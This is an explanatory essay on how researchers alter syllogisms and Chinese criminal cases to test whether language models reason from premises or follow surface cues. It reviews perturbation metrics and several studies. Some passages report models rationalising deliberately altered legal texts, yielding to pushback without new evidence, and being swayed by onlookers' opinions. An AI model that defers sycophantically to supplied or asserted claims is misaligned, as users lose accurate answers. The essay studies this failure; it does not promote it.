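# Do language models reason from premises or match surface patterns? The evidence from altered syllogisms

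## Syllogisms and two explanations of a correct answer

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. Aristotle described the form in the fourth century BC, and researchers now use it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model that gets a syllogism right may have worked out the answer from the premises, or it may have learned from its training text that certain words usually go with certain answers. Both explanations predict the same answer on a single problem, so researchers alter the problem and check whether the model's answer changes.

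### Form, validity and truth

Here is an everyday syllogism, one of several that Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use to explain the subject:

> All birds have feathers.
> Robins are birds.
> Therefore robins have feathers.

This syllogism has three terms. "Robins" is the subject of the conclusion, and "things with feathers" is its predicate. "Birds" is the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. The major premise is the one that contains the conclusion's predicate (all birds have feathers), and the minor premise is the one that contains its subject (robins are birds). In practical reasoning, the major premise is usually a general rule, and the minor premise is a claim about the case at hand.

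Each line of a classical syllogism is one of four types of sentence, and logicians label each type with a letter. S and P stand for any two groups of things, and "some" means at least one.

| Letter | Sentence | In terms of groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | All S are P | S ⊆ P (S lies wholly inside P) |
| E | No S are P | S ∩ P = ∅ (they share no member) |
| I | Some S are P | S ∩ P ≠ ∅ (they share at least one member) |
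| O | Some S are not P | S \ P ≠ ∅ (at least one S lies outside P) |

The mood of a syllogism is the letters of its major premise, minor premise and conclusion, in that order. The robin argument has the mood AAA. The figure of a syllogism is the position of its middle term. In the first figure, the middle term is the subject of the major premise and the predicate of the minor. In the second it is the predicate of both, in the third the subject of both, and in the fourth the predicate of the major premise and the subject of the minor. The robin argument is in the first figure, so its form is written AAA-1. Each of the three sentences can be one of four types, which gives 64 moods, and each mood can occur in four figures, which gives 256 possible forms. Only 24 of these are valid, and nine of the 24 need an extra assumption that some logicians reject. A program that answered "invalid" to every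 form would therefore be right on 232 of the 256, or about 91 percent.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The robin argument is valid because if all robins are in the group of birds, and all birds are in the group of feathered things, then all robins are in the group of feathered things. The same reasoning works for any groups, so another example from Poddar and colleagues, "all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk," is also valid, even though its first premise and its conclusion are false.

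An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." It is invalid because two groups can both lie inside a third without one lying inside the other. The fault is easier to see in another argument of the same form, AAA-2: "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects." People tend to miss the fault when the conclusion is believable, an error that psychologists call belief bias. The robin and mouse arguments pose a problem for anyone testing a language model. A model that accepts the first and rejects the second is right about both, but it could have ignored the premises and relied on knowing that robins have feathers and mice are not insects.

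### The legal version

Lawyers use the same pattern. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) gives the standard form, in which the applicable law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the court's judgment is the conclusion. The fit is looser than with robins, because someone has to decide whether a particular shove amounts to the "coercion" that a statute mentions, and the rules of the syllogism can't settle that. Once that is decided, the rest is deduction.

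Jiang and Yang put this description into a prompt for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had it name the charge in 800 real Chinese criminal cases, a hundred for each of eight charges. In one case, A kicked B to the ground after an argument and used coercion to take B's phone. When prompted to think step by step, the model listed the kick and the taking as separate acts and answered "theft and assault". With the syllogism prompt, it first wrote out the law on robbery, then the relevant facts, and correctly answered "robbery". Across all 800 cases, the model named the correct charge 68.5 percent of the time with the syllogism prompt, 64.5 percent with no special instruction and 58.75 percent with the step-by-step prompt.

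The gain over the plain prompt, 32 cases in 800, does not show that the model applied the law, because a prompt full of legal vocabulary might raise accuracy simply by making the official names of charges more likely. The errors are more informative than the score. They suggest that a model can answer wrongly while following its premises, or correctly without depending on them. In a case of negligent injury, the model wrote as its major premise that negligently causing serious injury constitutes *intentional* injury, and it then gave the wrong charge, which does follow from that rule. In a robbery case, the model cited the wrong article of the criminal code but still named the right charge. This may be only a slip over a number, but the number cannot have led to the answer.

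### Three routes to the same charge

The first explanation of a correct answer is premise-following, in which the model gives the answer because the premises support it and changes its answer when the premises change. The second is that the model responds to surface cues, which are words, phrases or positions that appeared with an answer in the training data but give no logical reason for it.

People often overlook a possibility between these two. A model might have learned a general rule of thumb that depends on the form of an argument but is not valid, such as "If both premises begin with *all*, accept a conclusion that begins with *all*." This rule works the same way for robins, whales and made-up words, so it is not just an association between particular words and particular answers. It correctly accepts the robin argument and wrongly accepts the mice argument.

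An example shows how the three differ. Suppose a simplified statute has two rules. Whoever takes property without the owner noticing commits theft, and whoever gets the owner to hand it over by lying commits fraud. The facts come from a theft case in Jiang and Yang. A sees B put a phone in a coat pocket and takes it without B noticing, so the answer is theft.

The second and third explanations make predictions only once we specify the cues and the rule of thumb. Suppose that phones and pockets are cues for "theft", that lies are a stronger cue for "fraud", and that a charge somebody names in the story makes that answer more likely. Suppose also that the rule of thumb checks only whether the facts contain a lie. If they do, it gives the statute's name for the offence that involves lying, and otherwise it gives the other name.

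| Change to the case | Premise-following | Surface cues | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: the statute exchanges the names "theft" and "fraud" | fraud | theft | fraud |
| Facts: A lies that he has come to repair the phone, and B hands it over | fraud | fraud | fraud |
| Facts: A lies that B's bicycle has fallen over, and takes the phone unnoticed while B looks round | theft | fraud | fraud |
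| Opinion: an onlooker remarks that this was fraud | theft | fraud | theft |

The repair story is the most obvious edit, but it cannot separate the three explanations because all of them predict the same switch. The bicycle story contains a lie, but B hands nothing over, so the fraud rule does not apply, and only a model that checks the whole rule will stay with theft. Exchanging the names exposes a model that relies on cues, but not one that uses the rule of thumb. Adding the onlooker does the same, since the onlooker's opinion is neither law nor fact and should not affect the answer. No single edit separates all three explanations, but the exchange of names and the bicycle story together do.

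The middle column has a weakness, because someone who believes in surface cues can nearly always think of another cue after seeing the result. If the model ignores the onlooker, perhaps it has only learned that onlookers' remarks rarely matter in stories of this kind. The explanation can fail a test only if somebody names the cue beforehand. A model also doesn't have to work the same way in every case. It could follow the premises in a two-line case and rely on cues in a ten-page one, so "did this answer depend on its premises?" is a better question than "does this model reason?"

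### Who has defended which view

*Beyond Accuracy*, a survey by Mondorf and Plank (2024), made the fullest case for surface cues. They defined reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises, and separated performance (how often the answer is right) from behaviour (how the system arrives at it). After reviewing studies of behaviour, they concluded that models tend to rely on surface patterns in their training data. One of these studies, by Dziri and colleagues, found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 handled a logic puzzle with many clues by matching it to patterns familiar from training, which failed on new or harder versions. In another, Zhang and colleagues removed certain statistical cues from the training data of BERT, an older and smaller model, and it then did better on unfamiliar logic problems. Hou and colleagues, however, looked inside two models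 and found signs of orderly, step-by-step processing. Mondorf and Plank still judged that current models "more closely resemble stochastic parrots" (systems that recombine text without understanding it) than systematic reasoners.

That verdict covers older models, those of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation. It predates OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which came out later in 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, working through the problem in words, before it answers.

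In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step while the logic stayed the same. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy collapsed completely, and near that point the models began to write less working although they had room for more. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accepted the finding but attributed it to the experimental set-up. Even if Apple's result stands, it bears only indirectly on this question, because a model that fails on a very long puzzle may still have followed the premises of every short one.

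By 2026 few people disputed that the models get hard problems right. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found researchers divided over how they do it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that Apple's results were wrong because of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University proposes that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. The rule of thumb in the table also falls between the two, though Kambhampati has in mind the piecing together of remembered examples. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose own study found models solving visual puzzles by shortcuts, worries that answers that are right for the wrong reasons can't be relied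 on outside the test. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that applies a procedure reliably, and is less concerned with whether anyone calls that reasoning.

Results in mathematics have settled part of this question. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced, among other results, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is for computers. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, dates the refutation to 16 October and the proof to 18 October. Each was formalized a day later in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a large batch of other new results in *Sharing AI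 progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had attempted, and 42 percent of the 372 came with a complete Lean proof.

The strongest models can produce proofs that pass Lean. Each such proof is a long chain of valid deductions, so the claim that language models can only match surface patterns is no longer tenable. On Kambhampati's account, a model can still find these deductions by stitching together plausible steps, without having learned a general method, because a machine can check results in mathematics and programming, and training can therefore reward whatever leads to a correct one. Bubeck replied, about an earlier proof of a famous geometry problem, that the model had produced it through its own chain of thought, with no help from Lean.

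The disagreement matters more for the stolen phone, because no proof checker can verify a charge of theft. A model that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis can surely apply a two-line statute. But we can't tell from the correct answer alone whether the model applied the statute in a given case or went along with the onlooker.

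## What altering a problem can and cannot show

We can edit the case as one way to test whether a model reasons from the law and the facts. If we add an onlooker who calls the phone theft a fraud, and the model's answer changes from theft to fraud, something other than the law and the facts has affected it. How much more we can conclude depends on how often the answer changes anyway, and on whether it would also have changed for a good legal reason.

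### Edits that should matter and edits that shouldn't

The onlooker's remark is a label-preserving perturbation, an edit after which the correct answer stays the same. Exchanging the names "theft" and "fraud" in the statute is a label-changing perturbation, because a different answer is then correct. A model that got the original case right by following its premises should keep its answer when the onlooker speaks, and should switch to the newly correct answer when the names change places. In symbols, with f for the model, x for the original problem, τ(x) for the edited one and y′ for the correct answer to the edited one:

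> Label-preserving edit: f(τ(x)) = f(x)
> Label-changing edit: f(τ(x)) = y′

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states this two-sided requirement for legal cases. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) had already paired invariance with what it called equivariance, a change of output when the meaning changes. It also explained that tests that change the correct answer are harder to build because there is no general method for producing such edits along with their new answers, whereas a program can add typing errors to any text.

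If a model's answer depended only on the premises, an edit that leaves the premises unchanged could not change the answer. So if the answer does change, it did not depend only on the premises in that case. An unchanged answer shows less, because it rules out only the influence of the one cue the experimenter edited.

An edit may change more than the experimenter intends. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5 percent of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5 percent of the time when the question used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. The two wordings are logically equivalent, but English speakers often say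 "Is it not correct that he left?" to invite a yes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models. Confusion should give a score near 50 percent, though, and 17.5 percent looks more like the result of consistently treating the question as an invitation to agree. If so, the edit changed the question, and the answers marked wrong are reasonable.

### Three scores

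The performance drop ratio compares accuracy before and after an edit:

> Performance drop ratio = 1 − (accuracy on altered problems ÷ accuracy on original problems)

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, used a ratio from an earlier benchmark, PromptBench, in their experiments on legal judgments. The ratio is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent gives 0.25, and so does a fall from 40 to 30. It does not adjust for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 80 percent to 25 is doing no better than chance, but its ratio is 0.69 rather than 1.

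The other two scores count answers that change, whether or not they were right:

> Invariance = unchanged answers after label-preserving edits ÷ number of label-preserving edits
> Change alignment = changed answers after label-changing edits ÷ number of label-changing edits

In this illustration with invented numbers, three models each answer 100 problems with each kind of edit. One follows the premises with occasional errors, one gives the same answer to every problem, and one gives unstable answers.

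| Model | Changes after 100 label-preserving edits | Invariance | Changes after 100 label-changing edits | Change alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-follower | 5 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Always the same answer | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unstable | 60 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.60 |

Ranked by invariance alone, the model that answers "theft" to everything would come first. Change alignment alone makes the unstable model look fairly sensitive to the law, and a model that changed its answer after every edit would get a perfect score. It is more informative to compare how often a model changes its answer after edits that should change it with how often it does so after edits that should not. The difference is 90 points for the premise-follower and zero for the other two models.

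Even the gap isn't enough, because a changed answer can be wrong. Suppose each case has four possible charges and the unstable model, when it changes its answer, picks one of the other three at random. Only about 20 of its 60 changes would then be correct. Counting changes can also penalize a correct answer. If a model wrongly calls a theft a fraud, and the edit turns the case into a real fraud, answering "fraud" again is correct but counts as a failure to react. Checking the new answer against the new correct one fixes both problems. Chen and colleagues do this in their detailed definitions, although the formula in their main text counts any change.

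It also helps to separate problems by whether the model got them right at first. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) does so for conversations in which a user disputes an answer. It counts unsupported yielding only when the model starts out right and gives way to pushback that contains no new information, and rational updating only when the model starts out wrong and corrects itself after getting relevant evidence. A method that reduces yielding can also reduce updating, as the title indicates, and a test that measured only yielding would miss this loss.

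Programming tasks show the same danger. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), models handled straightforward changes to a task better than subtle ones. When the change was subtle, they tended to reproduce a familiar solution to the original task. Versions trained to reason at length did no better. If the edits had left the correct answer unchanged, the familiar solution would still have been right and the models would have looked robust.

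### Flips that cancel out

Accuracy can stay the same when individual answers change. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and editing the problems turns 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, then 30 outcomes have changed, but accuracy is still 80 percent and the performance drop ratio is zero.

Poddar and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step to their syllogism prompts. Over 6,720 pairs of answers from 14 models, 389 went from right to wrong and 374 from wrong to right. These changes affected 11 percent of the pairs but produced a net loss of only 15 correct answers, or 0.2 percentage points.

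A model's answer can change even when the problem does not. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested shortcuts that make models cheaper to run. One of them, which stores a model's intermediate results in a less precise number format, changed about 3.4 percent of the answers. It turned 63 right and 61 wrong, so accuracy was almost unchanged. Running the same requests in a different order changed answers at roughly half that rate. An experimenter who edits a problem and sees a new answer therefore has to check whether the answer might have changed anyway if the model had seen the original problem again.

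Most of the apparent effect of altering a problem can disappear when it is compared with the effect of repeating the problem unchanged. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) made this comparison for multiple-choice questions, testing whether models changed their answers more when the options were reordered than when the same question was repeated. Reordering produced clearly more changes for only one model in that comparison, gpt-6-luna.

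### The harmless edit as a baseline

Repeating a prompt measures a model's randomness, but not its sensitivity to wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) draws on the theory of causal inference to argue that every targeted edit needs to be compared with an edit that preserves the meaning. Changing a patient's gender in a text requires changing some words, and the new words may change the answer whatever they mean. Any measured "effect of gender" therefore combines the effects of gender and wording. A paraphrase that changes about as much text while keeping the meaning estimates the effect of wording, and only the excess over that estimate supports a claim about gender.

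One test used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender words changed the answer of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9 percent of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it in 14.1 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. For a larger version, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, and that difference, though small, was statistically significant.

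The edit and the paraphrase it is compared with have to be of similar size. In a separate trial with a small Llama model from Meta, paraphrases that replaced 5 percent of the tokens (words and pieces of words) changed 6 percent of the answers to one question, while paraphrases that replaced 60 percent changed 14 percent. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and the reverse would overstate it.

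Yang and colleagues measure change in six ways. In the table, P and Q are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer before and after the edit.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of problems with a different answer after the edit | Only changes from one answer to another |
| Mutual information | Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) ÷ p(a)p(b)], for answer a before and b after | How well the old answers predict the new ones |
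| Phi coefficient | Correlation between old and new yes-or-no answers | 1 for full agreement, 0 for no relation, below 0 for reversal |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) | Σ P log (P ÷ Q), summed over the possible answers | Any shift in the probabilities |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Regression coefficient | β in: change in output = β × direction of edit + error | The size and direction of a shift |

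If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still yes, so the flip rate does not count the change, but both divergences do. They are much better for detecting small effects, but they require the model's probabilities, which some companies, including Anthropic, do not provide.

Several earlier findings shrank when compared with the effect of a paraphrase. Gourabathina and colleagues had concluded from a dataset called MedPerturb that a patient's gender and style of writing sway the medical advice of language models more than that of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama models, with four kinds of edit, three questions about care and five of the measures, for 120 tests in total. Only five tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase did, all of them for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender. Repeating the same prompt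 would have been too weak a control, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect larger than the model's own randomness, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

Tamkin and colleagues used their DiscrimEval test to find demographic bias in an older Claude model's decisions. On the Llama models, the raw effects were again large, but none of 14 contrasts of race, gender or age had an effect distinguishable from that of a paraphrase. Since the models differ, this doesn't refute the original result.

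The method can find effects where they exist. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender words flipped 87 percent of one model's answers and 96 percent of the other's. The method can also find effects that rarely change the answer. Two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, labeled short biographies "professor" or "nurse". Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's cut the odds of "professor" by about 40 percent, but hardly any answers flipped, because the odds usually favored one profession too strongly for a shift of this size to change the label.

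A null result here means that the targeted edit changed the model's answers no more than a paraphrase did, not that it had no effect. Some paraphrases may have altered the meaning slightly, which would make an effect of the targeted edit harder to detect, and the MedPerturb analysis had only 100 cases. A model can also be unreliable despite a null result. If it changes 15 percent of its diagnoses when the gender changes and 14 percent when a sentence is reworded, it is not especially sensitive to gender, but it still changes about one diagnosis in seven for no medical reason.

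### The token-bias study

Two years earlier, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, had tried to turn edits into a formal test of whether a model is a "genuine reasoner". By their definition, a model has token bias if changing some words, with the logic intact, shifts its answers in a predictable direction. They gave each model pairs of problems, an original and an edited version, and counted two kinds of pair. Call the number that the model got right only in the original version a, and the number that it got right only in the edited version b. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the data might overturn, was that a genuine reasoner makes only random slips, so that both kinds are equally likely. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, measures how far the counts depart from this:

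> z = (b − a) ÷ √(a + b)

One experiment used 200 syllogisms of a single form. A typical one has the premises that all roses are flowers and that some flowers fade quickly, and the conclusion that some roses fade quickly. This is invalid because the quick-fading flowers might all be tulips. The edit removed "all" and replaced "some" with "a subset of". When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 Turbo got only the original right in 60 pairs and only the edited version right in 3, a difference far larger than chance would produce (z = −7.2). Jiang and colleagues concluded that most models rely on the familiar sequence of "all", "some" and "some".

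The design can't support that conclusion, though the numbers are striking. All 200 syllogisms are invalid, so "no" is always the right answer, and a model that always said "no" would get a perfect score without reading them. If the new wording only made GPT-4 Turbo more likely to say "yes" to any argument, its accuracy would fall just as if its reasoning had got worse. The null hypothesis is also too easy to satisfy, because it holds whenever accuracy is the same on both versions, as it would be for a model that guessed at random.

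Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, did better on the edited problems. With the same instruction, it answered only the original correctly in 1 pair and only the edited version correctly in 20. Random slips would not easily explain a difference that large. But the test was only for a fall in accuracy, so it did not reject the hypothesis that Claude 3 Sonnet was a genuine reasoner. Across nine models and six prompt styles, the test rejected the genuine-reasoner hypothesis in 23 of 54 comparisons.

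A harmless edit would have helped most in another of the experiments, which used the Linda problem. In this problem, people read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, though a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. Jiang and colleagues showed each model one solved example before the test question. When the example was about "Bob" instead of "Linda", GPT-4 Turbo got 110 of 500 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 13 right that it had previously got wrong. They attributed this to the name Linda, but the Bob example also had a different biography, a different job and its two options in the opposite order, any of which might have caused the change.

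Newer studies still find the effect, and some have better ways of isolating it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without written reasoning. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average when well-known probability puzzles were disguised in new stories. The fall alone is hard to interpret, because a new story may be harder to follow and the stronger models sometimes recognised the puzzle anyway.

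Avena and colleagues' version of the Monty Hall problem is better evidence. In the classic puzzle, a contestant who wants the car picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host could have shown either sheep and would show the ordinary one only half the time. Staying is therefore twice as likely to win as switching. Several models still answered "switch". This is persuasive because a model relying on the puzzle's familiar form would give one specific wrong answer, the memorised one. Avena and colleagues conclude only that the models'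 mathematical ability is not yet stable, not that they lack it.

For the problem of a constant "no", Hasan and colleagues offer a simple correction. They calculate accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is right and on questions where "no" is right, and report the worse of the two as the model's competence floor:

> Floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is right, accuracy where "no" is right)

A model that always gives the same answer gets a floor score of 0, and one that guesses at random gets 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model answered "yes" to nearly everything, so its floor was 0.095 even though its overall accuracy was 54.8 percent. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Ambiguous negatives don't explain this, because only 10 models scored above 0.5 on questions without negation. However, Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever they could, so these figures describe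 quick answers.

### Unstable, swayed by a cue, or not reasoning

Some researchers draw broad conclusions from edits that change a model's answers. *LGMT* (2026), for instance, reports that renaming the symbols in a logic problem changes models' answers, and infers that models approximate logic by matching patterns. This inference combines three claims that need different evidence.

Repeating a problem or making harmless edits to it is enough to show that the model is unstable, provided that the experimenter counts how many individual answers change instead of measuring only accuracy. The experimenter doesn't need to know what caused the changes. *Exact on Paper* and the paraphrases of Yang and colleagues both show this instability.

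To show that a model uses an irrelevant cue, the experimenter has to name the cue beforehand and show that it moves answers in the predicted direction, and by more than a harmless edit of the same size. In the stolen-phone problem, the version in which the onlooker says "this was fraud" needs a companion version in which the onlooker says something equally long about the weather. If the cue is the named charge, answers should shift towards whichever charge the onlooker names, whether fraud or robbery. Trying several wordings also helps, in case one of them is odd.

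To show that a model does not reason from the premises, a test needs edits that change the correct answer, and the model's answers must fail to match the new one. The test also needs some assurance that the failure lies in the reasoning. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that most tests of sensitivity also demand other skills, such as knowledge of the subject or the ability to resolve an ambiguity, and that a model may fail because it lacks those instead. For example, if a statute is edited to swap the names of offences and a model still answers "theft", it may have treated the change as a misprint. Asking the model to restate the rule first would help to check this.

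None of the three claims implies another. The Qwen models used gender as a cue, yet the rest of the biography nearly always decided the answer. The imaginary model that always answers "theft" is perfectly stable and unaffected by onlookers, but it doesn't reason. The imaginary model that follows the premises is slightly unstable.

Success is open to the same kind of doubt. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a test of invariance can show that a model's answers depend on features that should not matter, but cannot establish that an answer is correct. Edits that change the correct answer to another known answer fill that gap, but only if the test also includes cases that a model using a shortcut would get wrong, such as the bicycle story for a model that merely looks for a lie.

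## Disturbing each step of a legal judgment

To reach a verdict, a court needs a rule, the facts of the case, and a step from these two to a charge. Hu and colleagues tried to disturb each of the three in turn. They had five language models pick the charge in 3,323 Chinese criminal cases from the LEVEN dataset and 15,806 from CAIL2018. The correct charge was listed with three similar ones, so the models had to make finer distinctions than that between theft and arson. The researchers then edited the prompts in ways meant to leave the correct charge unchanged, and calculated what share of its original accuracy each model lost.

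Their edits imitate mistakes from legal practice, such as a typing error, a legal term replaced by a near-synonym, or a search that returns the wrong statute. They argue that legal experts overlook such mistakes and decide by logic, so a model misled by these mistakes may not be using logic. They concluded that current models, meaning those available before the paper appeared in April 2025, were not robust. The five tested included GPT-3.5, from the family behind the first ChatGPT of 2022, and Farui, Alibaba's model for Chinese law. All five have long been superseded, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Researchers have since tried several parts of the study's design on newer models.

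The table applies the main types of edit to the stolen-phone case, in which A takes a phone from B's pocket unnoticed and the correct charge is theft. The wording is made up for illustration.

| Step | Type of edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | Add the provision on the right crime | The prompt quotes the rule on theft |
| Major premise | Add the provision on a similar crime | The prompt quotes the rule on fraud |
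| Major premise | Name a similar crime in the question | The question refers to "this fraud" |
| Minor premise | Replace words with synonyms | The "phone" becomes a "handset" |
| Minor premise | Insert an element of another crime | A tells B a lie |
| Minor premise | Set the scene | It is a rainy evening |
| Conclusion | Mention an earlier offence | A once served a sentence for fraud |
| Conclusion | Add an opinion | A pupil, or someone more senior up to a judge, thinks this is fraud |

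### The rule

All five models became more accurate when the prompt included the provision on the right crime. We would expect this if models reason from premises, since a model that is given the rule doesn't need to remember it. But a provision on theft contains the word "theft", and so does one of the four options, so a model could match the two without reading the facts. Including the right provision also makes the task much easier, because the main difficulty with four similar charges is deciding which rule fits.

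Quoting the provisions on all four charges would remove the hint, because each charge's name would then appear once. If a model's accuracy still improved, the gain would have to come from the content of the provisions. Swapping the names of two offences, as in the imaginary statute earlier, would be a stricter test.

The provision on a similar crime is a better test of deduction because it is genuine law and its only flaw is that the facts don't satisfy it. A model can rule out fraud by comparing the rule with the facts of the stolen phone, since B never handed anything over. The edit to the question has less to do with the rule, although Hu and colleagues class it with the major premise. Calling the case "this fraud" hints at the answer without adding any law, and a model might reasonably treat the hint as coming from someone who knows something about the case.

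*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much supplied legal text can improve or worsen a model's answers about European Union law. It uses 1,127 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of a language model, about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered with no documents, with the two relevant acts, and with versions of those acts that another model had altered. The alterations changed dates, the scope of a rule or the relation between two provisions, or added distracting information, so that the text led towards a wrong answer without stating it.

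| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would give a score of about 25 percent. The last two models scored well below that with altered documents, so something was drawing them to particular wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy towards citations, and suggest that reasoning models are more inclined to rationalise whatever text they receive than to question it.

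These failures can also be read as correct reasoning from false premises. If a regulation expired in 2019 and the altered text gives 2023, a model that concludes the regulation was in force in 2021 has followed its premises. It scores zero because the answer key still reflects the real law. Of the seven models tested, the three that scored highest with the correct documents scored lowest with the altered ones, as one would expect if both results came from a single skill, drawing conclusions from the supplied text. On this reading, the models' error was to accept the altered text. The prompt did allow them to discount misleading material, but a model given two official-looking acts has little reason to do so.

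The weakness also appears in medicine, although Molfetta and colleagues present it as most acute in law. When they ran the same test with medical exam questions, four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical text than with altered legal text. The two GPT-OSS models account for most of the apparent advantage of medicine, because they kept more than half of their medical answers right and only about one in seven of their legal ones.

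### The facts

In Hu and colleagues' study, replacing ordinary words in a case description with synonyms barely reduced the models' accuracy, but inserting elements of another crime (facts of the kind a statute lists as conditions for that crime) reduced it by 11 to 37 percent.

The contrast is evidence against the crudest version of the surface-cue explanation, that a model recognises a charge by the exact words that usually accompany it. If that were so, "handset" should have caused trouble, though some changes may have cancelled out. The models reacted most to legally relevant words. A model that applies statutes also has to notice these words, so the fault would lie in failing to check whether the other conditions of the crime are present. The rule of thumb from the first section has this fault, because it gives the answer "fraud" whenever the story contains a lie.

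But an inserted element may change the charge. In the stolen-phone case, the lie about the bicycle leaves the charge at theft, but the lie about repairing the phone makes it fraud. If A shows B a knife, the charge is probably robbery. The effect of an insertion depends on the rest of the story, so the same type of insertion will have different effects in many of the study's 19,129 stories. If an insertion changed the correct charge but the answer key still listed the old one, a model that gave the correct charge was marked wrong.

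Edits that changed the correct charge without a matching change to the answer key could partly explain why one model lost 11 percent and another 37, even though all the models faced the same edits. A model that overlooked the new fact would keep the old answer and be marked right, while one that took the fact into account would change its answer and be marked wrong. The model with the largest drop could therefore be the least discerning or the most attentive, and the accuracy figures alone can't show which. Lawyers could settle this by assigning charges to a sample of the edited cases without seeing the original answers.

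Scene-setting sentences avoid this difficulty, because a detail such as rain does not change which offence was committed. They also resemble what people write when they handle their own cases without a lawyer, since these people tend to include legally irrelevant details. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested models with such people in mind. It surrounded legal questions with descriptions of scenery that contained no instructions, legal terms or numbers. In a second version, it scattered the parts of the question among the descriptions. The test was deliberately mild, since nobody could mistake the scenery for facts of the case.

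Even so, the filler affected the models' legal answers. The sample was small and included only OpenAI models, and the same change sometimes moved two of them in opposite directions. A harmless scenic sentence of the same length can therefore serve as the baseline for an inserted lie. Researchers should subtract the damage done by the scenic sentence from the 11 to 37 percent before attributing the rest to the legal content.

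### Opinions and earlier offences

The third group of edits has a misleading name. The conclusion of a legal syllogism is the charge, which the model itself produces. Hu and colleagues instead added testimony for the model to take into account before it answers, such as a remark that some judge considers the case a fraud or that A has a criminal record. To disturb the conclusion itself, an experimenter would have to hold the premises fixed, present different conclusions, and ask whether each one follows, as experiments with abstract syllogisms do.

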